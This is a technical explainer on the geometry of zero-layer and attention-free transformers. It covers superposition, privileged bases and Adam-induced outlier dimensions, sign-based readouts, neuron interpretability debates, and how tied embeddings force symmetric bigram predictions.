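*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) derives how many active features a network of the toy model's form can identify, requiring only that the right outputs be nonzero. For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 vectors, it gives an exact limit up to which the network gets every combination right. That limit would be 14 features for a frame of about this size. If the network only has to succeed on most random combinations, the number of features can grow in proportion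 to d/ln n instead of √d. A zero-layer transformer needs to handle only one active token, so it is far from either limit.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma promises

Discussions of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to explain why so many directions fit. The lemma says that for any N points and any ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into

4 ln N / ( ε²/2 − ε³/3 )

dimensions changes every squared distance between the points by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. The number of dimensions depends on the logarithm of N and not on how many dimensions the points had originally. If the points are the origin and the one-hot vectors of all tokens, the map gives each token a vector of length close to 1, and the vectors are nearly orthogonal. For a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly orthogonal directions can therefore grow exponentially with d.

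The guarantee is weak at GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where the formula gives ε ≈ 0.39. A dot product depends on three squared distances, so it could be as large as 0.78, while random directions stay below about 0.22. To guarantee dot products of at most 0.1, the formula requires about 36,000 dimensions, although random directions would need only around 3,800.

The lemma also shows only that a suitable map exists. Proofs usually find one by drawing it at random, but training by gradient descent may not find one. The lemma does not limit the combined interference when many features are active, and it applies to any set of points, whether or not they are features.

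### Whether the tokens are the features

The simplest argument that a zero-layer transformer uses superposition has three premises: "the current token is *Barack*" is a feature, the model represents it as a direction, and there are more such features than dimensions. The second holds automatically because the embedding is a linear map with one column per token. The third follows from counting tokens and dimensions, so the argument depends on whether the first is true.

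Elhage and colleagues give some support for counting the compression of token embeddings as superposition. They write that superposition can occur in word embeddings and simply means having more features than dimensions. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat tokens as the basic features when they apply their theory to language models, although they describe this as a simple mapping.

One objection is that, by this argument, an untrained embedding filled with random numbers would also count as superposition, because it too has 50,257 columns and 768 rows. The claim would then describe the shape of the matrix, not anything the model has learned.

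A binary code shows more directly that whether compression counts as superposition depends on the choice of features. Suppose each token is numbered and its number is written as 16 binary digits, using +1 and −1, which is enough for 65,536 tokens. If each token's embedding is its successor's code and the output vectors are the codes themselves, the correct next token always has the highest logit. This is extreme superposition if the tokens are the features, because 50,257 directions share 16 dimensions, with overlaps of up to 0.875. But the same weights show no superposition if the features are the 16 digits, since each digit has its own orthogonal dimension. The digits are meaningless, however, which is a reason not to call them features.

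A zero-layer transformer also may not need to represent every token separately, because it only has to predict the next token, whereas the toy model has to reconstruct its input. If two tokens had the same next-token distribution, the transformer could give them identical embeddings without making its predictions worse.

Suppose "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" each make up one in 10,000 tokens, and the tokens that follow them differ only 2% of the time. Merging the two embeddings would raise the average loss by less than 0.000003 nats, so training would do very little to keep them apart as inputs. On the output side, distinguishing two tokens lowers the loss only if they follow different tokens.

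On the rival view, the features are properties that many tokens share, such as being a noun, starting with a capital letter or belonging to a particular language. A token's embedding is the sum of the directions for its properties. If there are fewer than 768 properties, each can have its own orthogonal direction, and the model compresses the vocabulary without superposition. The embeddings of "cat" and "dog" overlap because both words are nouns for animals, and this overlap is useful information rather than noise.

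Shared properties could also outnumber the dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the embeddings of ambiguous words combine several directions from a larger shared set. For example, the most important directions for "tie" lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. On this account, features active at the same time interfere with each other again, because one token has several active properties. The conclusion that features never collide holds only if the tokens themselves are the features.

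Shared properties do not easily explain pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", because no general property of first names predicts "Obama". The model has to store something specific to "Barack". This suggests that an embedding combines a shared part, which takes up a limited number of directions, with a token-specific remainder, and that the remainders overlap in the rest of the space.

The three views make different predictions about a trained embedding:

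| The features are | Overlaps between tokens | Variation across the 768 directions | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tokens | Mostly around 0.036, whatever the tokens mean | Roughly even | Overlaps keep shrinking |
| Fewer than 768 shared properties | Large between tokens with common properties | Concentrated in some directions | Stops helping once every property has a direction |
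| Shared properties plus token-specific remainders | Large within groups, small after removing the shared part | A few strong directions and a long tail | Mainly improves token-specific predictions |

A zero-layer transformer's function does not fix the angles between its embeddings, so testing these predictions on one requires some care. Multiplying W_E by any invertible matrix and W_U by that matrix's inverse leaves every logit unchanged, but it can move close embeddings apart or distant ones together. If the model ties W_E and W_U, only rotations and reflections are possible, and these preserve angles. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect when it applies to both matrices, because it favors the equivalent pairs with the smallest total squared weight.

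Full-size models provide some evidence against the purely shared view. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between rows of the unembedding in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. If a fixed number of shared properties determined the output vectors, the overlap would have stopped falling once every property had a direction. But the mean squared overlap between random vectors also scales as 1/d, so the result doesn't show that training arranged the tokens to avoid interference. These models also use context, and their unembeddings may have to make distinctions that a bigram table does not require.

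### Words that occur together

The early toy models mostly used independent features, but words in real text are strongly correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on word occurrences in Wikipedia passages. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and had value 1 if the word appeared anywhere in the passage and 0 otherwise.

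They found that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When a related word was absent, the ReLU and a negative bias could suppress the false signal. The clearest case is "Beatles", which the network could barely reconstruct when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the real passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

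The months of the year formed a circle, because each month tends to appear with its neighbors. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the network did not need the ReLU to separate them. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, and by their definition PCA on correlated features can be a form of superposition. Elhage and colleagues treat PCA as the alternative to superposition, so whether the months are in superposition depends on which definition is used. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the 522 most frequent words as linear superposition. They counted 4,073 others as nonlinear superposition, because only a nonlinear readout could recover those words well enough.

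Narrow bottlenecks and weight decay both favored the linear, PCA-like arrangement. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each represented word to have a vector of length about 1, so the total squared weight grows with the number of words. The PCA-like arrangement has a total squared weight of only d, the number of bottleneck dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

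This differs from what Elhage and colleagues saw with correlated features. Their networks tended to give such features orthogonal directions, and placed them close together only when there was not enough room. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments every principal component carried substantial variance, while in real text a few components capture much of it.

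If tokens are the features of a zero-layer transformer, they mostly cannot be in linear superposition. For equally frequent one-hot tokens, no direction has more variance than any other, so PCA cannot retain more variance by choosing some directions over others. On average, a linear readout from 768 dimensions could explain at most 1.5% of the variance in whether a given token is present.

The input also never contains two tokens, so one can't help with another as "December" helps with "Christmas". Any clusters or circles in the embedding would have to come from the predictions. Similar embeddings are useful for tokens with similar successors, whether or not those tokens appear near each other in the text.

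Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They gave a small network pairs of cities, drawn from 1,000 large US cities, and trained it to predict the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to exploit. The network still arranged the cities as on a map, using two directions in the embedding to encode their coordinates. Keeping only those two directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%, so the network relied mostly on two numbers for each city.

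## Whether a single dimension of the residual stream has a meaning

The architecture of a zero-layer transformer gives no reason to expect a single dimension of the residual stream to have a meaning, although training can still give it one. Interpreting a model would be much easier if each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream tracked one thing, such as plural nouns or French words. The network that Prieto and colleagues trained on pairs of cities stored its map in two directions of the embedding, but a direction usually mixes many dimensions, so a city's coordinates were not necessarily two of the numbers in its embedding.

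### The change-of-basis argument

As described earlier, an untied zero-layer transformer gives the same logits if M W_E replaces W_E and W_U M⁻¹ replaces W_U, for any invertible matrix M:

(W_U M⁻¹)(M W_E) t = W_U W_E t

The numbers in the residual stream, however, do change.

For the language that repeats A, B, C, D, a two-dimensional model can place the output vectors of the four tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A positive first number in the residual stream raises the logit of A, lowers that of C and has no effect on B or D. Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves the output vectors to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A positive first number now raises the logits of A and D and lowers those of B and C. Both models assign the same probabilities, so the meaning of the first dimension depends on which model one looks at.

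With 768 dimensions, M has 589,824 entries, and one can choose them so that the new first dimension is almost any weighted sum of the old dimensions. If a researcher found a dimension that tracked French words, there would be an equivalent model in which no single dimension tracked them.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other axes. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, according to the argument above. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) argues that the same is true of transformers in general, because every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices that can absorb M. But the argument only compares finished models, so it doesn't determine which of the equivalent models training will find.

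### Design choices that favor some axes

Several common choices restrict M to rotations and reflections. One is tying the weights, because the two replacements are then consistent only when M⁻¹ = Mᵀ, which is the definition of a rotation or reflection.

Weight decay on both matrices has a similar effect. Among equivalent models, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when

W_E W_Eᵀ = W_Uᵀ W_U

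and from there only rotations and reflections keep it at its minimum.

RMS normalization, which many recent models use before the unembedding, divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its entries, which is the vector's length divided by √d. Rotations preserve this length but stretches do not, so only rotations of the basis still leave the model's output unchanged, with the weights adjusted to match.

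Even with all three of these choices, no axis stands out, because a rotation can point the first axis anywhere. The axes are distinguished only if something treats the entries of the vector separately.

The older LayerNorm does this to a limited extent. It subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). This singles out one direction, but not the 768 axes. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Folding a trained model's gains into the next matrix leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but each gain gets its own gradient during training, so the axes matter then.

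Dropout sets random entries to zero during training. If a logit comes from a single entry, dropout sometimes removes all of it. If it comes in equal parts from 768 entries, dropout removes roughly the same fraction each time, and the random variation is about 28 times smaller. So dropout also depends on the axes, but it favors features that do not line up with them.

The optimizer matters most in practice. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the initial weights rotates the whole training path. Adam, which trains most language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), SGD's step is proportional to (1, 0.1), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the first axis had pointed along the gradient, Adam would have followed the gradient exactly.

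Finally, the starting values can favor an axis before training begins, for example if one coordinate is much larger than the others. Independent normal draws with equal spread favor no direction on average.

### Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimizer

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This should not happen in a random basis, because a feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate.

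Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. If every feature points in a random direction, the entries of an activation vector follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero entry out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280.

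The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. A random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

Kurtosis can miss axes that carry meaning. In the 16-digit binary code described earlier, every axis has a meaning, yet the kurtosis is only about 1 because every entry is +1 or −1. Elhage and colleagues warn that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a basis is unprivileged.

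They first suspected that LayerNorm caused the heavy tails. They replaced it with an RMS normalization that had one learned scale for the whole vector, which treats all rotations alike. The model performed just as well, and the tails were, if anything, heavier.

They then tested whether the limited precision of floating-point numbers was responsible. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, one with the same rotation for all layers and the other with a separate rotation for every read and every write. Both trained as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

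With the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared once the activations were rotated back into the basis the layers used. With independent rotations, they nearly vanished even after the activations were rotated back. The outliers therefore seem to arise only when many layers work in the same basis. Of the remaining operations, Adam depended most strongly on the basis, so the researchers tentatively identified it as the cause, though they did not test this directly.

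Caples and Neuhaus ran that test in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so the model did not need the outliers to predict well.

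This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model. It is less clear whether Adam would do the same in a zero-layer transformer, because only two matrices share the basis and there are no layers to reinforce each other. An outlier dimension also need not have a meaning. These experiments measured how large the dimensions get, which is little evidence of what information they hold.

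### Ten digits in one or two dimensions

SGD neither favors nor avoids individual axes, so if the starting values single out a dimension, SGD can keep using it. In *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers*, Larry Dial demonstrates this with a zero-layer transformer whose ten tokens are the digits 0 to 9. The input weights start as random draws from a normal distribution, the output weights start at zero, and SGD trains both on cross-entropy.

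In the simplest scenario, the residual stream has one dimension and the digits are independent of each other, with 9 ten times as common as 0. The model has 20 numbers, an input number and an output number for each digit. The logit of 4 after 3 is the input number of 3 times the output number of 4. Because the preceding digit carries no information about the next, the best prediction is the overall frequency of each digit, called the unigram distribution. The ten input numbers converge to one shared value, and the output numbers come to reflect the digit frequencies. This lowers the loss from 2.30 nats for a uniform guess to 2.15 at best.

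With a second dimension and the same data, the model spreads the pattern over both dimensions. Dial observes that the input vectors end up on a line. To see why, suppose the output vector of digit b is ln P(b) times some vector w. The predictions are correct whenever w · e_a = 1 for every input digit a, and in two dimensions the input vectors e_a that satisfy this equation for a given w form a line. Very few of the possible vectors w lie exactly along an axis, so training from random values almost never finds one.

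The third scenario changes only the starting values, setting the first coordinate of every input vector to 10. After training, the first dimension holds the entire learned pattern, and the output numbers in the second dimension are still zero. One step of SGD explains most of this. At the start, all predictions are uniform, so the step changes digit b's output vector by

η (P(b) − 1/10) m

where η is the learning rate and m is the average input vector, weighted by how often each digit occurs. The first coordinate of m is 10. The second is an average of random draws that partly cancel, with a typical size of 0.36. The effect on the logits of an average input is proportional to the squares of these coordinates, 100 and about 0.13. The first dimension therefore fits the pattern roughly 800 times faster, and once it has done so, almost no gradient remains for the second. Dial gives the same two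 reasons in words: the inputs share a sign in that dimension, so their gradients add up, and they are large.

In the last two scenarios, the digits 0 to 8 follow a similar rising distribution, but 9 always comes after 3. When training starts from random values, the model again mixes both dimensions and learns to predict 9 after 3 with near certainty. When the first input coordinate starts at 10, the first dimension handles the pattern that applies to every input, and the second contributes more to predicting 9 after 3. This division makes sense because the large coordinate is at first identical for all ten digits, so it cannot help tell 3 apart from the rest.

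The outcome resembles an earlier construction in which one entry of every embedding equals 1 and the matching entry of each output vector holds ln P(b). Here training produces something similar on its own, provided that the starting values point in that direction. The shared pattern need not lie along an axis. If every input had started near (7.07, 7.07), SGD would have put the pattern along the diagonal, and neither dimension alone would have held it.

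### Dimension 275

Dial then studied a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, 11 layers and no bias on its output. It has attention, which makes it much richer than the models with ten digits. Its loss fell from 10.8 to 3.6 nats over 600 training steps. By the end, the model predicts roughly the unigram distribution if all of the residual stream's length goes into dimension 275 with a negative sign. Neurons can push it further down when the context is ambiguous and back up when they detect something specific, which is why Dial calls the direction an uncertainty vector.

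Dial traces this role to the token " the", which makes up 3.36% of the training text. Its initial embedding happened to have its one extreme value, −3.72, in dimension 275. The dimension's initial average over the text was −0.22, one of the furthest from zero among the 768 dimensions. " the" accounts for about −0.125 of this, so the other tokens together must have contributed nearly as much.

Nearly every training run should begin with some dimension about as lopsided as this one, because a few tokens make up much of any English text and their random embeddings do not cancel out in the average. If the initial values have a standard deviation of 1, the four most common tokens alone give each dimension's average a typical size of 0.066, and the most extreme of 768 such averages would usually be above 0.2.

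The lopsidedness then grew through a feedback loop. In the first step, only the unembedding could learn, because it started at zero and passed no gradient back to the rest of the model. Tokens that often follow " the" moved toward the embedding of " the", which made their output values in dimension 275 more negative. Only about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens moved this way, but they were common, so the average weighted by frequency fell to −0.0035 even though the plain average over the vocabulary rose to 0.005.

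In the second step, the feed-forward layers began to learn. Each neuron was active for about half of all inputs and pushed those inputs toward the output vectors of the tokens that came next. Since common next tokens now had negative values in dimension 275, the average push there was slightly negative. Each input activated about 16,000 of the 33,792 neurons, so these small pushes added up, and 98% of the activations moved further down. From then on, the unembedding received negative values after almost every token, not only after " the", and the cycle repeated.

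By step 600, dimensions 360 and 573 had similar but weaker roles. Dimension 360 favored capitalized tokens without a leading space, as at the start of a document, and dimension 573 favored tokens that continue a word. To find the best vector for predicting the unigram distribution, Dial trained all 768 entries of a single vector while keeping the unembedding fixed. The trained vector's loss was 7.73 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess and 7.66 for the unigram distribution itself. Roughly half of the vector's magnitude was in dimension 275 and a quarter in each of the other two, so the uncertainty vector in this model is concentrated in three dimensions rather than one.

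The uneven start does not fully explain why a single axis came to dominate. The average embedding also had small values in the other 767 dimensions, and dimension 275 held only about 1% of the embedding's squared length. Under SGD, the shared pattern should have developed along the average embedding as a whole. Some part of the training probably treated the axes separately and amplified the largest coordinate. A per-coordinate optimizer such as Adam is the obvious candidate, but Dial does not name the optimizer used in this run.

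The evidence for " the" as the seed also comes from a single training run. Dial did not retrain with a different starting value for the token, which would have shown whether the role moves to another dimension. The role itself is more plausible, because it has been useful in other models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes neurons that shift predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution. Dial also notes that an output bias could model token frequencies directly, reducing the pressure to reserve a dimension for them.

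Even on a generous reading, this shows a meaning for only three of the 768 dimensions. The pattern they hold is the one most likely to get a dimension of its own, because it helps predict the next token after every input. Dial found no other dimensions with the same dynamic.

### Reading only the signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Signs Were Always There*. They argue that one can read each dimension of a residual stream individually, and that the sign of each number carries the content while its magnitude carries the strength.

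The simplest test replaces every entry of the final residual stream with +1 or −1 and passes the result to the unembedding. Across four language models, each tested on 200 prompts, this preserved 56–94% of top-5 accuracy, measured against the full model's own predictions. Top-1 accuracy was lower, at 36.5–65%. Shuffling the signs across the dimensions reduced top-5 accuracy to zero.

These results would be surprising if signs had meaning only in a special basis, but signs preserve much of a vector's direction in almost any basis. The cosine of the angle between a vector h and its own signs is

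Σ |h_i| / ( √d ‖h‖ )

After a random rotation, the entries of h look like draws from a normal distribution, and this cosine is about √(2/π), or 0.80. In the earlier example with 50,257 random output vectors, the right token had a logit of 15. Replacing the embedding with its signs, rescaled to the same length, would lower this to about 12, and the highest logit among the other tokens would still be near 2.3. In real models, the other tokens' logits are closer to the right token's, so accuracy would fall more, but the method doesn't require any axis to have a meaning.

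Comparing tokens by their signs works for a similar reason. In a random basis, two vectors at an angle θ have opposite signs in about θ/π of their coordinates. With 2,560 dimensions, the width of two of the models, this fraction is accurate to about one percentage point, or less than two degrees of angle. Tokens with similar vectors therefore have similar signs whichever way the axes point.

The natural control is to rotate the activations and the unembedding together, which leaves the full model's predictions unchanged, and then take the signs. The paper does not do this. Shuffling the signs does not replace it, because the shuffled vector points in an unrelated direction, which would ruin the predictions in any basis. The paper's other controls, which use untrained models and random sets of tokens, show that training creates structure in the vectors, but this structure could consist entirely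 of the angles between them.

A rotation might even improve the sign-only predictions. Outlier dimensions lower the cosine between a vector and its signs, because the signs give a large entry the same weight as a small one. If one dimension holds half of the squared length and the rest are roughly normally distributed, the cosine falls from 0.80 to about 0.58. In the paper, keeping only the signs of the 800 largest entries works about as well as keeping them all, or better. This would also hold in a random basis, because for 2,560 normally distributed entries, dropping the small ones raises the cosine from 0.80 to 0.86.

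Other results from Nalagatla and colleagues seem closer to the question. For 175 concepts, such as animals, metals and emotions, they measured how well the sign of a single dimension separates a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. In Gemma 3-4B, the best dimension for a concept scored 0.877 on average, which means that the share of positive signs differed by about 75 percentage points between the two groups. Random sets of tokens scored only about 0.63 even at the high end.

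This rules out chance, but the best of 2,560 random directions might also separate the animals well if their vectors are close together. Only a comparison with rotated axes would show how much the raw axes add.

They also found that a small neural network, which could combine dimensions in complicated ways, detected concepts no better than logistic regression did. They take this as a sign that the dimensions work separately. But logistic regression can learn a weighted sum in any direction, and rotating its inputs hardly affects it. Its success shows that a linear boundary separates the concepts, which would be true for any choice of axes.

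Even if the raw axes turned out to be better than random ones, the paper's results would not imply that each dimension has its own meaning. A concept in its catalogs typically involves dozens of dimensions, and the same dimension contributes to many concepts. When the researchers flipped a concept's signs inside a running model, the logits of its tokens fell only after they had flipped more than about 200 to 500 dimensions.

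### Why clean neurons do not settle the question

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that the individual neurons of language models are mostly understandable. The essay's main estimate, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into sparse parts.

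The 90% figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. thezvi points out that the figure is also not directly comparable with the result of a 2023 project that judged only about 2% of neurons readable.

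Suppose, however, that the neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks. The change-of-basis argument does not apply to them, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the layer computes. The only changes of basis that commute with ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. The architecture therefore makes the neurons' axes special, and it makes sense to ask what each neuron means.

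The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and a zero-layer transformer has no neurons. In the variant with feed-forward layers, each neuron reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to another. If each neuron represents a single feature, these directions have meanings. But with GPT-2's usual proportions, each layer has 3,072 neurons for 768 dimensions, so most of these directions cannot line up with the axes.

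### Better axes than the raw ones

In a zero-layer transformer, the logit table W_U W_E does not depend on M, so axes derived from it avoid the problem. The singular value decomposition writes the table as

W_U W_E = Σ_k σ_k p_k q_kᵀ

Each term pairs a list of scores for current tokens, q_k, with a list of scores for next tokens, p_k, and σ_k is the size of their effect. One can inspect a term by looking up the highest-scoring tokens in each list. Adding a constant to all the next-token logits for a given current token changes the table but not the probabilities, so it is best to subtract each current token's average logit before computing the terms.

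Singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, so they cannot all line up with meaningful properties whose directions are not. Singular vectors are also not unique when two singular values σ are equal. In the four-token language on the square, both singular values are 10, so any rotation of the two singular vectors is equally valid.

In GPT-2 small, which ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, the leading singular direction of the embedding is almost exactly parallel to the average token vector. The next two singular directions distinguish tokens that begin with a space from tokens that do not. Dimension 138 appears to track how common a token is, but it also contributes heavily to the leading singular direction, so it may be the most visible part of a direction that spans many dimensions rather than a dimension with its own meaning.

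Independent component analysis uses the shape of the distributions to remove the ambiguity of equal singular values. It first rescales the embeddings so that their variance is the same in every direction, which undoes any stretching by M. It then rotates them to make the coordinates as independent as possible, usually by making their distributions as far from normal as possible. The resulting components are the same for every M, apart from their order and sign.

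On the square, axes through the corners give each coordinate a kurtosis of 2. Axes turned by 45 degrees give a kurtosis of 1, which is further from the normal value of 3, so the method chooses them. On these axes, each token is one combination of two binary digits. The method's main limitation is that it finds at most d components, so if the embedding stores more features than dimensions, some features cannot have their own component.

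A sparse dictionary can have more directions than the embedding has dimensions. It represents each embedding x as a sum of a few dictionary directions, typically by minimizing

‖x − D c‖² + λ Σ_i |c_i|

where the columns of D are the directions, c holds their strengths for this token, and λ sets the price of using them. The columns of D have a fixed length, since otherwise the strengths could shrink without limit. This suits the view that an embedding combines shared properties with something specific to the token. Rotating the embeddings only rotates the dictionary, but stretching them changes which errors count as large. In a zero-layer transformer, one can avoid this by measuring the error in the logits, as ‖W_U (x − D c)‖², and scaling the dictionary directions by their effect on the logits too.

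A dictionary for the square with four directions and no negative strengths would give every token its own direction. Independent component analysis finds two binary digits in the same weights. So even axes that do not depend on M reflect an assumption about what the features are.

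## What feed-forward layers add when there is no attention

If the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices, an attention-free transformer with feed-forward layers can make only predictions that a zero-layer transformer could also make. The feed-forward layers matter more when the model ties the two matrices, and they change how training proceeds in either case.

### Folding the layers into the embedding

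The residual stream for the current token a starts as e_a. Each feed-forward layer, like any final normalization, computes its output only from the vector it receives, so the final vector, f(a), depends only on the current token.

A zero-layer transformer with the same unembedding, and with f(a) as column a of its embedding matrix, produces the same logits after a as the deeper model, W_U f(a). All the limits on zero-layer transformers therefore also apply to the deeper model. Its logit table has rank at most d, its loss cannot go below H(next | current), and a token whose output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others cannot rank first.

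With GPT-2 small's dimensions, twelve feed-forward layers contain about 57 million weights. After training, one could replace the old embedding table with the new one, which is the same size, and delete all of these weights without changing any predictions.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) uses this idea in a language model that keeps its attention layers. Its feed-forward layers receive only the token's original embedding, so their outputs can be computed once for the whole vocabulary and stored. Because attention still acts between the layers, each layer needs its own table of outputs. The feed-forward layers' contribution to performance drops noticeably after the first few layers, which may mean little is left to compute from the token alone.

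The equivalence also makes neurons easier to inspect. In a model with one feed-forward layer, W_in W_E shows how strongly each token drives each neuron, and W_U W_out shows how each neuron changes each logit. Elhage and colleagues describe both products for transformers with attention, where a neuron's input also depends on earlier tokens. Without attention, a given token always produces the same activation in a neuron, so a list of V activations and a list of V logit effects describe the neuron completely, though they may still not suggest a simple meaning.

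### Position embeddings

Learned position embeddings, as in GPT-2, complicate the equivalence. A zero-layer transformer that adds a vector p_i for position i has the logits

u_b · e_a + u_b · p_i

so a position shifts the logits in the same way whatever the current token is. Suppose "red" comes before "wine" at even positions and before "car" at odd positions, while "fast" does the opposite. The model's log-odds of "wine" over "car" are one number for the token plus one number for the position. They would have to be positive for "red" at even positions and "fast" at odd positions, and negative for the other two combinations. But both pairs of log-odds have the same sum, so this is impossible.

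A feed-forward layer can learn patterns that depend on the combination of token and position. A zero-layer transformer would need a separate embedding for each combination to do the same, or 51 million columns for GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,024 positions. The rank limit stays the same, but the lowest possible loss becomes H(next | current, position).

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings instead. As *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains, these add nothing to the residual stream and act only when attention compares two positions. Removing attention also removes them, so the original equivalence holds.

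### Tied weights make a zero-layer model symmetric

If W_U is the transpose of W_E, the logit table of a zero-layer transformer is W_Eᵀ W_E. The logit of b after a is e_a · e_b, the same as the logit of a after b. So "Obama" gets the same logit after "Barack" as "Barack" gets after "Obama". Text is not always symmetric in this way. In the glossary's example, " The" often follows a period but is rarely followed by one.

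The symmetry affects more than single pairs. If z_a is again the log of the softmax's denominator after token a, then

exp(z_a) q(b | a) = exp(e_a · e_b) = exp(z_b) q(a | b)

This is the condition for a reversible Markov chain. If the model generated a very long text, every pair of tokens would appear about equally often in either order, so "Obama Barack" would be about as common as "Barack Obama". Adding an output bias for each token would not change this, because the chain would still be reversible.

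A token's score for repeating itself is the squared length of its vector, ‖e_a‖². After "Barack", "Obama" can score higher than "Barack" only if the vector for "Obama" is longer. The same holds whenever the correct top prediction is a different token. A language that repeats A, B, C, D is therefore impossible to learn, because each vector would have to be longer than the one before it, all the way around the cycle.

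In fact, a tied zero-layer transformer of any width cannot beat a uniform guess on this language. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so averaging the table over the four rotations of the cycle cannot make it worse. After averaging, every token gives logit g₀ to itself, g₁ to both its successor and its predecessor, and g₂ to the token opposite. The squared length of e_A − e_B + e_C − e_D cannot be negative, which implies

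g₁ ≤ (g₀ + g₂) / 2

The exponentials of g₀ and g₂ then add up to at least twice the exponential of g₁, so the successor's probability is at most 1/4 and the loss is at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With separate matrices, two dimensions were enough to reach a loss of 0.013 nats.

### How a feed-forward layer breaks the symmetry

With one feed-forward layer F, the logit of b after a becomes

e_b · e_a + e_b · F(e_a)

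The second term can differ from e_a · F(e_b), so the table no longer has to be symmetric.

Four neurons are enough for the A, B, C, D language. The tied embeddings are at the corners of the square, each with length √5, and each token has a neuron whose input weights point in that token's direction. Only the current token's neuron is then active. Its output weights subtract the current token's vector and add the next token's, so the final vector after A is e_B, and the logits are exactly those of the untied model.

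This design works for any vocabulary whose embeddings are distinct and equal in length. A suitable negative bias keeps each neuron inactive for every token except its own, and the output weights can then turn that token's vector into any other vector. A tied model with one neuron per token can therefore match any untied zero-layer transformer of the same width.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across all its layers, fewer than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A tied model of the same width with one feed-forward layer has about 43 million weights, while an untied zero-layer transformer has 77 million. The tied model therefore cannot produce every table that the untied one can, although it may come close for the tables that matter in real text.

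In GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, applying the unembedding directly to a token's embedding nearly always gives that same token the highest score. The other layers therefore have to override a strong tendency to repeat the input. They probably do this partly in the early layers, since the subnetworks that *Bigram Subnetworks* identifies are concentrated in the first feed-forward layer.

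### What changes during training

A tied matrix uses one vector for a token's input and output, but the best input vector depends on which tokens come after the token, and the best output vector depends on which come before it. "A" and "an" come after much the same words but mostly before different ones, so with separate matrices their output vectors can be close together while their input vectors are far apart. Bertolotti and Cazzola, in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, connect tying to the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. "A" and "an" fit this idea only if context means the preceding words.

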